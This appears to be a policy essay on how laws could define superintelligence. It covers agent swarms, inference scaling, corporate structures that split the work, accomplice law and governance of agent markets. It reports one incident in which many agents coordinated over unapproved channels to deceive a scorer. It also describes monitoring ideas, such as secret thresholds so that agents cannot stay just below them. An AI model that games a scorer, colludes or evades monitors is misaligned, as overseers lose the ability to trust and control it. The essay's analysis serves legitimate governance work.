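A much smaller case raises the same difficulty. Researchers at Anthropic used three personal subscriptions to Claude to produce a computer-checked proof of another well-known theorem, about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. The agents took three days and collaborated only through Prove2Me. Under this test, they would have counted as three systems if the subscribers had been strangers, even though they produced a single proof together.

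The Hugging Face agents show that "control" needs a definition. It could mean either the right to direct agents or actually directing their work. OpenAI had that right over all the agents it launched, including the great majority that never found the message board, but other agents did much of the actual directing. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, limits its guidance on multi-agent risks to "governed" settings, where there is control over the configuration and deployment of every agent. It warns that even in these settings a collection of safe agents may not be safe. Although OpenAI chose how its agents were configured and deployed in July, they organised themselves.

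**A shared goal** separates some cases well. The 1,000 agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem shared a goal, unlike a thousand copies answering different customers. Whether traders share one depends on how the goal is worded, because they all want to make a profit, but each for a different owner. Agents can also share a goal without being one system. For example, agents at a hundred unrelated laboratories might all be looking for a treatment for the same disease.

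Wording is only part of the problem, since goals can change. OpenAI gave the agents in the Hugging Face incident separate tasks, and therefore different goals, but many then adopted a common goal of deceiving the scorer. METR could establish this because it had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning and roughly $400,000 worth of free model use to analyse them. A regulator with only the original instructions would have found no shared goal.

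A developer can also withhold the goal from most of the agents. An orchestrator designing an aircraft can send one agent questions about alloys and another questions about airflow without mentioning the aircraft.

**Communication** is a fact that an inspector can sometimes check in a log. As a test, it is too broad for a market, where every offer is a message, and would also make most of the internet a single system. But a law that counted only direct messages would miss the Fermat team, which worked largely through a database, and groups whose members never need to communicate. Kim and colleagues tested one team design with no messages between agents, and the voting agents that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle did not discuss their votes.

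Official plans of which agents can communicate with each other are also unreliable. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were not supposed to be able to communicate, but they did so through a main message board and several other channels. The main board appears to have carried most of the traffic.

**Functional dependence** is closest to what a capability threshold is meant to measure. An assessor would test the group, then test its members alone, and compare the results. If the group does no better than its best member, as in the Minecraft tasks, testing that member is enough, and it hardly matters whether the group counts as one system. If the group does much better, testing the members separately would understate its capability.

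To test whether many agents count as one system, an assessor has to compare the whole group with a single agent. Removing one agent and checking whether the result changes doesn't work for large groups, because losing one of 999 helpers would barely affect the result. By that method, no agent is necessary, so none is part of the system. The assessor also has to decide whether the single agent gets the group's whole computing budget or just one member's share. If it gets the whole budget, a large team's advantage may be mostly speed.

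A test based on dependence also has no natural limit, since traders depend on other traders and all of them depend on the electricity supply. A workable rule would have to count only contributions to the cognitive work. Even then, a market might qualify as one system, because its prices combine information that no single participant has. Evidence would also be hard to get. METR had unusual access to the agents' reasoning and still found it difficult to tell how much the group had gained from coordinating.

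Functional dependence is probably impractical as a first test, because a regulator can't run experiments on every possible combination of agents in the world. It could instead use common control and communication to pick out likely groups, then test what those groups can do together. It could still easily overlook a group with different owners and no visible communication channel, such as the sellers that matched prices using public listings.

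In the Ardley example, the products do not share weights, but a test of common control would count all three as one system even if no customer ever connected them. The products communicate and depend on each other only in the assembled version, which is controlled by the customer rather than Ardley. The shared goal also appears only in that version, and the twelve experts would share it only if answering the planner's questions counts as pursuing the planner's goal.

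## What if a model crosses the threshold only when it is run?

Splitting up a capability takes several components or agents, but a developer with a single model may be able to stay under a threshold more simply, because a model's performance depends partly on how someone runs it. A model might fall short of superintelligence when an assessor tests it before release, then cross the threshold a month later with the same weights because a user lets it reason for longer or connects it to better tools.

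### How a model improves without retraining

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token can depend on everything it has written so far. If it can write more before answering, it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Models also choose tokens partly at random, so a user can ask the same question many times, get different answers and keep the best. Tools make up for particular weaknesses, such as using a calculator for arithmetic. A scaffold can combine all of these methods with a memory for long tasks.

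*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) used published scores of models with such techniques to estimate how much more training compute a developer would need to match those scores without them. A technique had a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5 if the developer would need five times as much. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

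| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts and mathematics | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Letting it give subtasks to copies of itself, keep a memory and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
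| Generating 100 answers and submitting the one that a trained verifier rates highest | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

These figures are rough, and each applies to particular kinds of task, whereas extra training tends to help more generally. They also describe models from 2023 or earlier. Developers now train models to reason at length and use tools before release, so a current model already has much of this help when an assessor first sees it.

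The amount of reasoning can still vary enormously. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference compute helps about as much as five times as much training compute (10^0.7). By that rule, 10,000 times as much inference compute helps about as much as 630 times as much training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷. Ord warns that many techniques reach a plateau where more compute stops helping, and that getting past it takes substantial research. But he adds that laboratories were quickly finding ways to use more compute before reaching a plateau.

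Some measurements support this. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The company's chart also showed a score of about 7%, which the forum post *o3*, written at the time, interpreted as the result of a single attempt. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American in 2025 that extending another model's thinking time from minutes to hours gave "surprising gains".

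Comparisons from 2026 gave mixed results. Anthropic's cooperating agents found many more security flaws than its separate agents did, though they also processed more text. In TasteVal, splitting the work between two agents made no measurable difference.

### Three hundred attempts and a billion tokens

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Over 300 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that it fails every time is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An assessor who allowed only one attempt would almost certainly record a failure.

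This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model has some chance on every problem. If it reliably solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99, its average success rate is also 1%, but it will still solve only 1% of the problems after 300 attempts at each.

The user also has to find a right answer among the 300, and voting won't help when right answers are this rare. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. On average it would accept three right answers and about three wrong ones, and the user would have to guess which were right.

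Lean is an unusually good checker for mathematics, but not every proof comes in a form it can check. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after hearing from experts the company thought at least five of the model's proofs were probably right, but a sixth that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

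Under S. 2938, a superintelligence has to match people in most domains, and in many of those, such as management or diplomacy, no tool can check answers the way Lean checks proofs. Ord also expects extra inference to help most on tasks whose solutions people can verify objectively or that would take a person a long time. Repeated attempts are therefore more likely to make a model superhuman at mathematics than to make it a superintelligence. Longer reasoning and better tools may help in more domains.

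Where a good checker exists, the extra attempts take little compute compared with training. A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and each token. (Parameters are the numbers in the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token.) If a model with 10¹¹ active parameters produces 10⁹ tokens on a problem, it uses about 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²⁰ operations. That is 1/50,000 of the EU AI Act's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

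A billion tokens is enough for 300 attempts of about 3.3 million tokens each. If a law added this job's compute to the training total, the total would barely change. The estimate leaves out some of the extra compute needed to process very long texts, and bigger jobs can use far more compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, notes that inference sometimes uses as much compute as a small training run.

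### Do stronger models need less help?

The best evidence that scaffolds are becoming less important also comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published papers that solved or made progress on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number of problems attempted at about 4,000. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which they estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. They conclude that this rules out swarms of 10,000 agents.

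Eight months earlier, on the First Proof problems, OpenAI's researchers had sometimes prompted the model to refine its reasoning, and ChatGPT had helped check the work. When Anthropic's agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem a second time, they also worked without their special platform, although they had a head start.

If this continues, a simple test at release will miss less. But a single prompt can still start a lot of computation, and an assessor who allowed ten minutes instead of three hours might have seen few of these proofs. One of the most important results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer from this that it used far more than three hours of compute. If so, the same model could do more than the standard procedure revealed.

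It is also unclear how much scaffolding the model had. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI did not disclose its procedure, and asks whether the model wrote each proof in one go or worked through repeated rounds. If it worked in rounds, the "single agent" might have had a fairly elaborate scaffold. The October results are therefore good evidence that people have to do less to get the best out of a strong model, but weaker evidence that the software around it no longer matters. They don't suggest that inference-time compute has stopped mattering.

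### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The definition of superintelligence in S. 2938 covers more than what a product does when it is tested, because it includes AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the three characteristics. A court might not need those words for a model that only has to run longer, because running longer doesn't change the model, and each characteristic already concerns what the AI "can enable" a device or software to do. A model that outperforms people only after reasoning for a month on each question can, in that sense, enable software to outperform people.

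The definition counts modifications only if they are easy, but it puts no limit on the cost of running the model. A court might well refuse to count a performance that costs $10 million a question, but it would have to find that limit outside the definition's wording.

Fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) is more clearly a modification, and so, arguably, is adding tools or a new scaffold. It then matters who has to find the change easy. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, xAI says that customers can roughly approximate it by sampling the ordinary Grok 4 several times. Most customers could do that. Getting past one of Ord's plateaus might take a laboratory's own researchers months, so a definition would cover more models if it were based on what the developer finds easy rather than what a typical customer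 does.

The low cost of fine-tuning raises the same problem. Davidson and colleagues found that it usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and 1% of that is $500,000, which a large company could easily pay but most hobbyists could not. They warn that many more people can afford to enhance a leading model than to train one.

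The available tools also change. A developer may release a model that nobody can easily turn into a superintelligence, and a year later someone else may publish a scaffold that turns it into one. The model would then meet the definition although its developer had done nothing new. Under a ban with prison sentences, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose, a court would probably be reluctant to punish the developer for the original release, but it might be more willing to do so if the developer kept selling access after learning about the scaffold.

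### What "readily" means for guns

American firearms law has used a similar phrase since 1968. The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that will fire, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to fire. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) applied this definition to kits of parts that buyers assemble at home. Under its rule, whether a kit can readily be converted depends on factors such as time, ease, expertise, equipment and the availability of other parts. The proposed text, which Small Arms Review printed, also listed expense. It described a process as "readily" done if it is reasonably quick and easy, even if it isn't the quickest or easiest.

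In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the argument, made by manufacturers and others, that the Act could never cover such kits. The justices used the example of a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

The justices decided whether that was easy enough by comparing the kit with a starter gun, which another part of the definition lists as a weapon. A person with no special knowledge needs less than an hour to convert a starter gun to fire bullets. The kit took no more time, skill or equipment than that, so it also qualified.

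Courts could use much of this reasoning for AI. The ATF's factors are more precise than the word "easily" alone, and a published scaffold could count in the same way as the YouTube instructions. But S. 2938 names no example like the starter gun. Drafters could add one by specifying a change that always counts as easy, such as connecting a model to a scaffold that anyone can download. They could also set a budget, such as a week's work by one programmer and $10,000 of computing.

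The comparison is imperfect. The kit came with every necessary part, and its obvious purpose was one reason the U.S. Supreme Court called it a weapon even before assembly. A general-purpose model has no single obvious purpose, and a user may get the scaffold and computing power from other suppliers. It is also easy to tell whether a pistol fires, but experts may disagree about whether a modified model outperforms people in most domains.

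The ruling also did not settle how far the Act reaches. The challengers had argued that it covers no kits at all, so the justices only had to find that it covers some. The justices compared the harder cases to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. AI developers would face the same uncertainty, and might not learn whether the law covers their models until someone sues or prosecutes.

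### Use inside the developer

S. 2938 defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to an advanced system outside the developer's custody. A developer can therefore keep a model in its own data centre, build the best possible scaffold and let its staff run the model for months without deploying it. Such use can be very productive. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an "internal frontier model".

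The bill's testing duties would apply whether or not a developer deploys anything, even if it has only taken steps to start the training run. The Department of Energy could also demand the system's "interface engine or other implementation", which might include the scaffold. But the only use the bill would prohibit is deployment without complying with the testing duties. A developer that complied could run its model internally however it liked.

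If a later ban used this definition and prohibited only deployment, a company could legally own and use a superintelligence as long as it gave no outsider access. The Sanders and Casar proposal avoids this by also forbidding development, but it would have to define when development happens if a model crosses the threshold only in use. The offence might occur when training ends, when an engineer finishes the scaffold, or when someone first runs the model with the scaffold for long enough.

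### When to test

Testing a model once, at release, is the cheapest option, and the developer then knows whether the definition covers the model. It works best if the assessor allows the model plenty of reasoning time and later improvements are small. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a level of capability below the one considered dangerous. The size of the buffer is hard to choose because the techniques they reviewed vary widely in effect. Some improved a model about as much as training it with five times the compute would, and others as much as training it with over twenty times the compute. A buffer large enough for the best techniques would therefore also cover many models that never come near the threshold.

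Testing with the best known scaffold would make the result less arbitrary, but there may not be one best scaffold. Teams of agents improved performance on financial analysis but worsened it in Minecraft, so an assessor would need different scaffolds for different domains. The test would also need a compute budget. At $100 to $1,000 a problem, a test with 4,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A large developer could afford that for each major release, but not every week. The developer will usually know its model's best scaffold before the assessor does, so the law should require the developer to share it with the assessor.

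Even a thorough test can miss capabilities that people discover later. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten mathematics problems. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000, according to a company statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026). An Anthropic mathematician then reported that Claude Fable, which was already public, had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours from a generic prompt (eWeek, *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*).

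Continuous retesting could detect discoveries like this. S. 2938 does not require it, but calls for proposals from the Department of Energy on "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud computing. Retesting is most useful for models that customers use over the internet, because the developer can withdraw them or limit how long they run. If a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies after a failed retest. High running costs would offer some protection, and Ord expects them to make published weights less useful and less dangerous.

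He also points out that any threshold that counts inference would depend partly on how people use a system, although compute thresholds were meant to pick out dangerous AI systems. A developer could then fall out of compliance because a customer bought more computing time.

A reasonable compromise would be to test models before release or extensive internal use, with strong scaffolds and a stated compute budget. The regulator could then retest only after particular events, such as the publication of a much better scaffold, a large fall in the price of inference, or a surprising result from a comparable model. Developers would at least know in advance what could change their legal position.

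In the Ardley example, the planner would pass a single test in a plain chat window. It might fail a test with the best known scaffold if the assessor included the twelve experts and the code-rewriting tool, since anyone can buy them. A few hundred lines of code would probably count as an easy modification under factors like the ATF's. But if Ardley joined the products only for its own staff, the combined system would not count as deployed under S. 2938.

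## Can developers avoid the definition by dividing the work among companies?

If Ardley joins its products for its own staff, a regulator at least knows which company to hold responsible. When several companies contribute, a ban has to specify which of them "develops" the superintelligence. It also matters which of them could stop the system and which know about the whole of it, because criminal courts usually require proof that a defendant knew what was going on. On all three points, the regulator's case gets weaker as the companies become less closely connected.

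### Affiliates of one group

A parent company can place each component in a different subsidiary with little more than paperwork. In practice, the parent develops the whole system, knows about it, and can stop it by instructing its subsidiaries. Under the law, there may still be several separate developers, or none.

Under S. 2938, a bill before the U.S. Congress, a developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system. The verbs are alternatives, so one system can have several developers. A parent company that planned the system "designs" it even if a subsidiary did all the other work. A parent that only holds shares is harder to cover, because it does not "own" its subsidiary's model. Shareholders don't own a company's assets, a point the U.S. Supreme Court applied to parent companies in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). The bill has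 no rule on affiliates.

The bigger gap is that the verbs apply only to systems above the bill's 10²⁶ threshold. If every subsidiary's model stays below it, the group may contain no developer. A drafter writing a ban could apply the same verbs to superintelligence instead. The parent that designed the combined system would then be a developer, but a programmer who "codes" one small part of it might be one too, because the bill doesn't say whether working on a part counts as working on the system.

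California's frontier AI law, SB 53, treats persons under common control as affiliates, even if that control runs through intermediaries. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company with high revenue can't escape those duties by moving its model into a subsidiary with no sales.

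SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the revenue test by splitting up, but it doesn't combine their training compute. Suppose three affiliates each train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the group earns $10 billion a year. Each model falls below the compute threshold for a frontier model, so none of the affiliates is a frontier developer, and the revenue test doesn't apply to them.

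The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes SB 53 and the laws that New York and Illinois have since enacted as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so SB 53 is also not a ban. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November 2026. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face incident, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

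The European Union has recently made it easier for one regulator to see what a whole group of companies is doing. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that since 27 July 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had sole responsibility for supervising certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. These are systems where the same provider, or providers in the same group, developed both the system and the model. The change doesn't make a group's separate models count as one model, though.

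### Independent companies under contract

Suppose a company with no AI of its own writes a specification, hires five unrelated laboratories to build one component each, and pays a sixth to combine the components. The company has the best claim to be the developer, since it designed the whole system and will own it. The laboratories may know very little about the project, and one that receives an order for a model that answers chemistry questions has no reason to suspect anything. Any of them could refuse to deliver, but if its component is replaceable, that would only delay the project.

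The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act explains that a model's "provider" is whoever develops it or "has a general-purpose AI model developed" and then markets it under its own name. A ban with similar wording, covering anyone who develops a superintelligence or has one developed, would apply to a company that commissioned the work even if it wrote none of the code.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover joint projects. If a consortium has a model developed and markets it, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. This rule works when the project produces one model. But if a company commissions five models from five laboratories, each model is regulated separately, and the company could be the provider of all five without any of them crossing the threshold.

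The American texts are less clear. Under SB 53, a developer is someone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training". Ordering and paying for a training run might count as initiating it, but the definition doesn't cover this explicitly. In S. 2938, the word "designs" probably best fits a company that wrote the specification.

### A supplier and its customer

Much more often, one company sells access to a model and a customer writes the scaffold. If the combination is a superintelligence, the customer has "developed" it in the ordinary sense of that word, although the supplier did nearly all the work. The customer knows what the finished system can do, and the supplier may find out from the traffic on its servers. The supplier can cut the customer off unless it has published the model's weights.

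Under the EU guidelines, a customer who modifies a model in principle takes on the legal role of provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.) The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

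For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the customer would have to use more than 10²⁵. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model.

Few customers will come close to meeting the criterion. Davidson and colleagues reported that fine-tuning usually takes under 1% of the compute used in the original training, which is over thirty times too little. Adding a scaffold uses no training compute. A customer could therefore turn a model into a superintelligence without becoming its provider, because the criterion measures the compute used to change the model, not how much more the model can do afterwards.

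The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could depart from it and apply the principle about significant changes in capability. That would help with fine-tuning that is effective but uses little compute. It would help less with a scaffold, because a scaffold does not change the model. The customer would probably count as the provider of an AI *system* that contains the model, a role with different duties.

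The Commission deliberately chose a high bar so that companies could build on existing models without heavy regulation. It notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they do show how the Commission intends to enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In this arrangement, the Commission can therefore act against the supplier, who can often stop the system even though the customer built it.

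SB 53 also places its duties mainly on the supplier, since a customer who has trained nothing is not a frontier developer. The law's definition of deployment includes giving others a model to combine with other software, so it covers supplying a model for use in a scaffold. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. A ban could use a similar test to distinguish the suppliers of a planner or an expert model from the supplier of a spellchecker. The test has limited force in SB 53 because, as Latham & Watkins points out, the law does not make developers liable for downstream harm.

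### What general law adds

A ban doesn't have to list everyone who might take part. If it creates a crime, as Sanders and Casar propose, existing U.S. federal law extends liability to people who agree to commit the crime, help with it or get someone else to commit it. Courts can also sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner.

| Rule | What someone has to prove | When it applies |
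|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | The companies agreed to do what the ban forbids and intended it to happen; under the general federal statute, one of them also took a step towards it | Even if nobody finishes the superintelligence |
| Aiding and abetting | The company helped, knew what the crime involved and meant it to succeed | Only if someone commits the crime |
| Causing another to act | The company wilfully got someone else to do the forbidden thing | Even if the other person is innocent |
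| Disregard of corporate separateness | The owner controlled the company and misused its separate legal form, for example to commit fraud | Only if the company itself is liable |

A contract is good evidence of an agreement, but conspiracy requires an agreement to bring about the forbidden result. The laboratory that built a chemistry model agreed only to build that model. It would be a conspirator only if it knew of the larger plan and joined it.

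Two Supreme Court cases show when a supplier counts as part of a customer's conspiracy. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court refused to treat people who had supplied sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a country doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The company had encouraged the large orders, and morphine, unlike sugar, was a restricted product. Under this reasoning, a company that supplies a component useful only in a superintelligence is more likely to be treated as a conspirator than one that supplies a general-purpose model.

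The court again took a strict view of accomplice liability in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and kept supplying those dealers. The justices unanimously held that this was not aiding and abetting, because the makers had to do more than remain indifferent to what the dealers did. By that standard, an AI company that suspects some customers are assembling a forbidden system but keeps selling to everyone on the same terms is probably not their accomplice.

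Deliberate ignorance is a weaker defence. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A supplier that switched off its logs to avoid seeing what a customer was building could fall within that rule.

If a developer divides the work among companies in its own group, a court could disregard their legal separateness, but courts do this reluctantly. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court confirmed that a parent company is liable for what it does itself, but not merely because it owns and controls a subsidiary. Emails showing that the parent's engineers ran the project may therefore be more useful to a prosecutor than an argument for disregarding corporate separateness.

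All of these rules extend liability for breaking the ban to more people, but they don't change what the ban forbids. If three separate products never count as one superintelligence, an agreement to build and connect them is an agreement to do something legal, and a court that looks past the subsidiaries finds no violation to attribute to the parent. Drafters have to fix this problem in the definition itself, by making it cover separate products that work together as one system.

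The rules on accomplices also apply only if the ban is criminal. S. 2938 provides for fines without saying whether they are criminal or civil. Congress has never passed a general statute on aiding and abetting civil violations, as the Supreme Court noted in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), so a ban with only civil penalties would need its own rule on accomplices.

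Such a rule could require less than intent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February, would protect frontier developers from liability for mass deaths and billion-dollar damage if they published safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means ignoring a known serious risk, which would describe some suppliers who don't want their customers to build a superintelligence but expect them to.

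The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes further in its ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. According to its preamble, the ban covers providers who intend that use and also those who lack reasonable safeguards when the use is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A customer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose. If a superintelligence ban copied this, even a supplier that had agreed to nothing would have to show either that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the combination or that it had taken sensible steps to prevent it. This seems to fit the supplier's position better than accomplice law does, although it would make selling any strong component riskier.

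### Companies in different countries

A group could train its planner in one country and its expert models in another, then join them in a country with no ban. As amended in July, the EU's AI Act still applies to any provider that places systems or models on the EU market, wherever the provider is established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The guidelines also allow a foreign supplier to avoid this responsibility by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the places where others may distribute or use its model. If a customer then builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU anyway, the customer becomes the model's provider. Someone is therefore responsible once the product reaches the EU, but the Act would not cover a system that a company assembled and used entirely outside the EU, with no effect on anyone in it.

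S. 2938 covers systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". That includes trade between the United States and other countries, but American courts presume that a statute does not apply to conduct abroad unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Criminal prosecution is also difficult, because countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places. A company could therefore carry out the incriminating step, assembly, in the country with the weakest law. A country with a ban could still restrict exports of the components if its officials could recognise them.

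### Agents that meet in a market

In the other arrangements, at least one company knows about the whole system. But hundreds of unconnected companies could each run a few specialised agents that advertise their skills, hire one another and pay for the results. Together, the agents might solve problems that would otherwise require a superintelligence, though no company would have designed the combination or know about it. Any owner could switch off its own agents, but other agents would take over their work.

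None of the texts discussed so far identifies a developer in this case. Conspiracy requires an agreement between people or companies, and the owners have never met. Their software agents may have made thousands of small bargains, but none of these is about building a superintelligence. It is also unsettled when a court would treat a bargain between programs as an agreement between their owners.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that general intelligence may well appear first in a group of agents that delegate tasks to one another. The paper calls this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". Individual agents have uneven skills, but delegation allows each task to go to whichever agent does it best.

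They expect this mainly for economic reasons. A leading model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents where these are good enough. Shared communication standards then make the agents easy to combine. The paper's example is a financial report that four agents produce together and none could produce alone.

A network of agents might become a general intelligence gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues think this could happen even without an orchestrator, if agents buy the skills they lack. People could also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the goals. There may be no clear moment when the network becomes a general intelligence, so the researchers suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across many fields. A monitor could also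 look for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily with each other.

Their proposal is to govern the market in which the agents interact, with four layers of protection.

- The market's own rules come first. Agents would trade in a partly closed environment, with controlled connections to the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Each would have an identifier that nobody can forge, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner, and the same would apply to agents that other agents create. A permanent record would log their transactions. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity rose abnormally fast.
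- Every agent would have to meet minimum safety standards before entering, including a reliable way for authorised people to shut it down.
- Human overseers, helped by software, would monitor the whole market for sudden jumps in collective ability. They would keep some of their warning thresholds secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.
- Outside the market, governments would supply liability rules, insurance requirements, limits on concentrated power and international coordination.

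The market could also cap what groups of agents can do. If one group began to take over the available computing power, or its test scores suddenly rose, the operator could quarantine it. An agent might have to deposit money before taking on high-stakes work and would lose the deposit if it behaved maliciously or negligently.

This does much to solve two of the problems with a market that no company controls, because the monitors could know about the whole and the operator could stop it. The identifiers would also help in the other three arrangements, because an investigator could trace each agent to a company and see which companies share an owner.

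This approach is less successful at finding someone responsible. An identifier shows who owns an agent, not who developed the superintelligence. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity instead of blaming each employee, and suggest something similar for groups of agents. But a firm exists because someone registered it, and it has directors who can receive a court order and assets to pay a fine. A group of agents that merely trade with each other has no directors or assets of its own. The deposits would provide some money, but only for particular tasks.

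A law could avoid the difficulty by requiring the market's operator to detect and stop dangerous combinations, without treating the operator as their developer. For this arrangement, that would probably work better than expanding the word "developer" to cover hundreds of companies that each did something harmless. The law would still have to specify how capable a group may become, and the paper gives no figure.

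Getting agents into the market at all is harder. *Distributional AGI Safety* builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which treats an unplanned agent economy with open boundaries as the default. A safe market would compete with that open economy while charging for deposits, insurance and safety checks. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that safer agents may be slower and more expensive, and hope that safety certificates will let them charge more. That might keep honest companies in the market, but a company that wants to avoid a ban would go elsewhere. Governments would therefore have to make registration compulsory and, as Tomašev and colleagues accept, make sure that no country offers a safe haven.

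Compulsory registration would need central enforcement, but powerful people, or the patchwork itself, might capture the institutions that run the market. The Hugging Face incident also suggests that monitoring will be difficult, since agents all run by one company still found unapproved channels. The researchers acknowledge that many of their measures don't exist yet.

In the Ardley example, the affiliates fall outside both SB 53 and S. 2938 because neither law adds their training runs together. The EU's one-third criterion would not make the customer the provider of Ardley's models. If a criminal ban covered the assembled system, the customer would be the obvious defendant, and Ardley's liability would probably depend on whether it had intended its customers to combine the three products.

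## How can a law count separate parts together?

Conspiracy and accomplice rules apply to a group of companies only if the definition first counts their products together as one superintelligence, which is the purpose of an aggregation clause. Lawmakers have written such clauses for mergers, air pollution and chemical weapons. An arithmetic clause adds up quantities, a relational clause groups items by ownership, place or plan, and a functional clause depends on what the parts do together.

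### Adding up purchases

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US antitrust agencies before large acquisitions. The law counts the total the buyer ends up with, which prevents a buyer from avoiding notification by acquiring its target a little at a time. According to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*, a deal is reportable only if, as a result of it, the buyer will hold more than $133.9 million of the other company's shares, assets or other interests. This figure took effect on 17 February 2026, according to Pillsbury's *FTC Announces HSR Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026 Transactions*.

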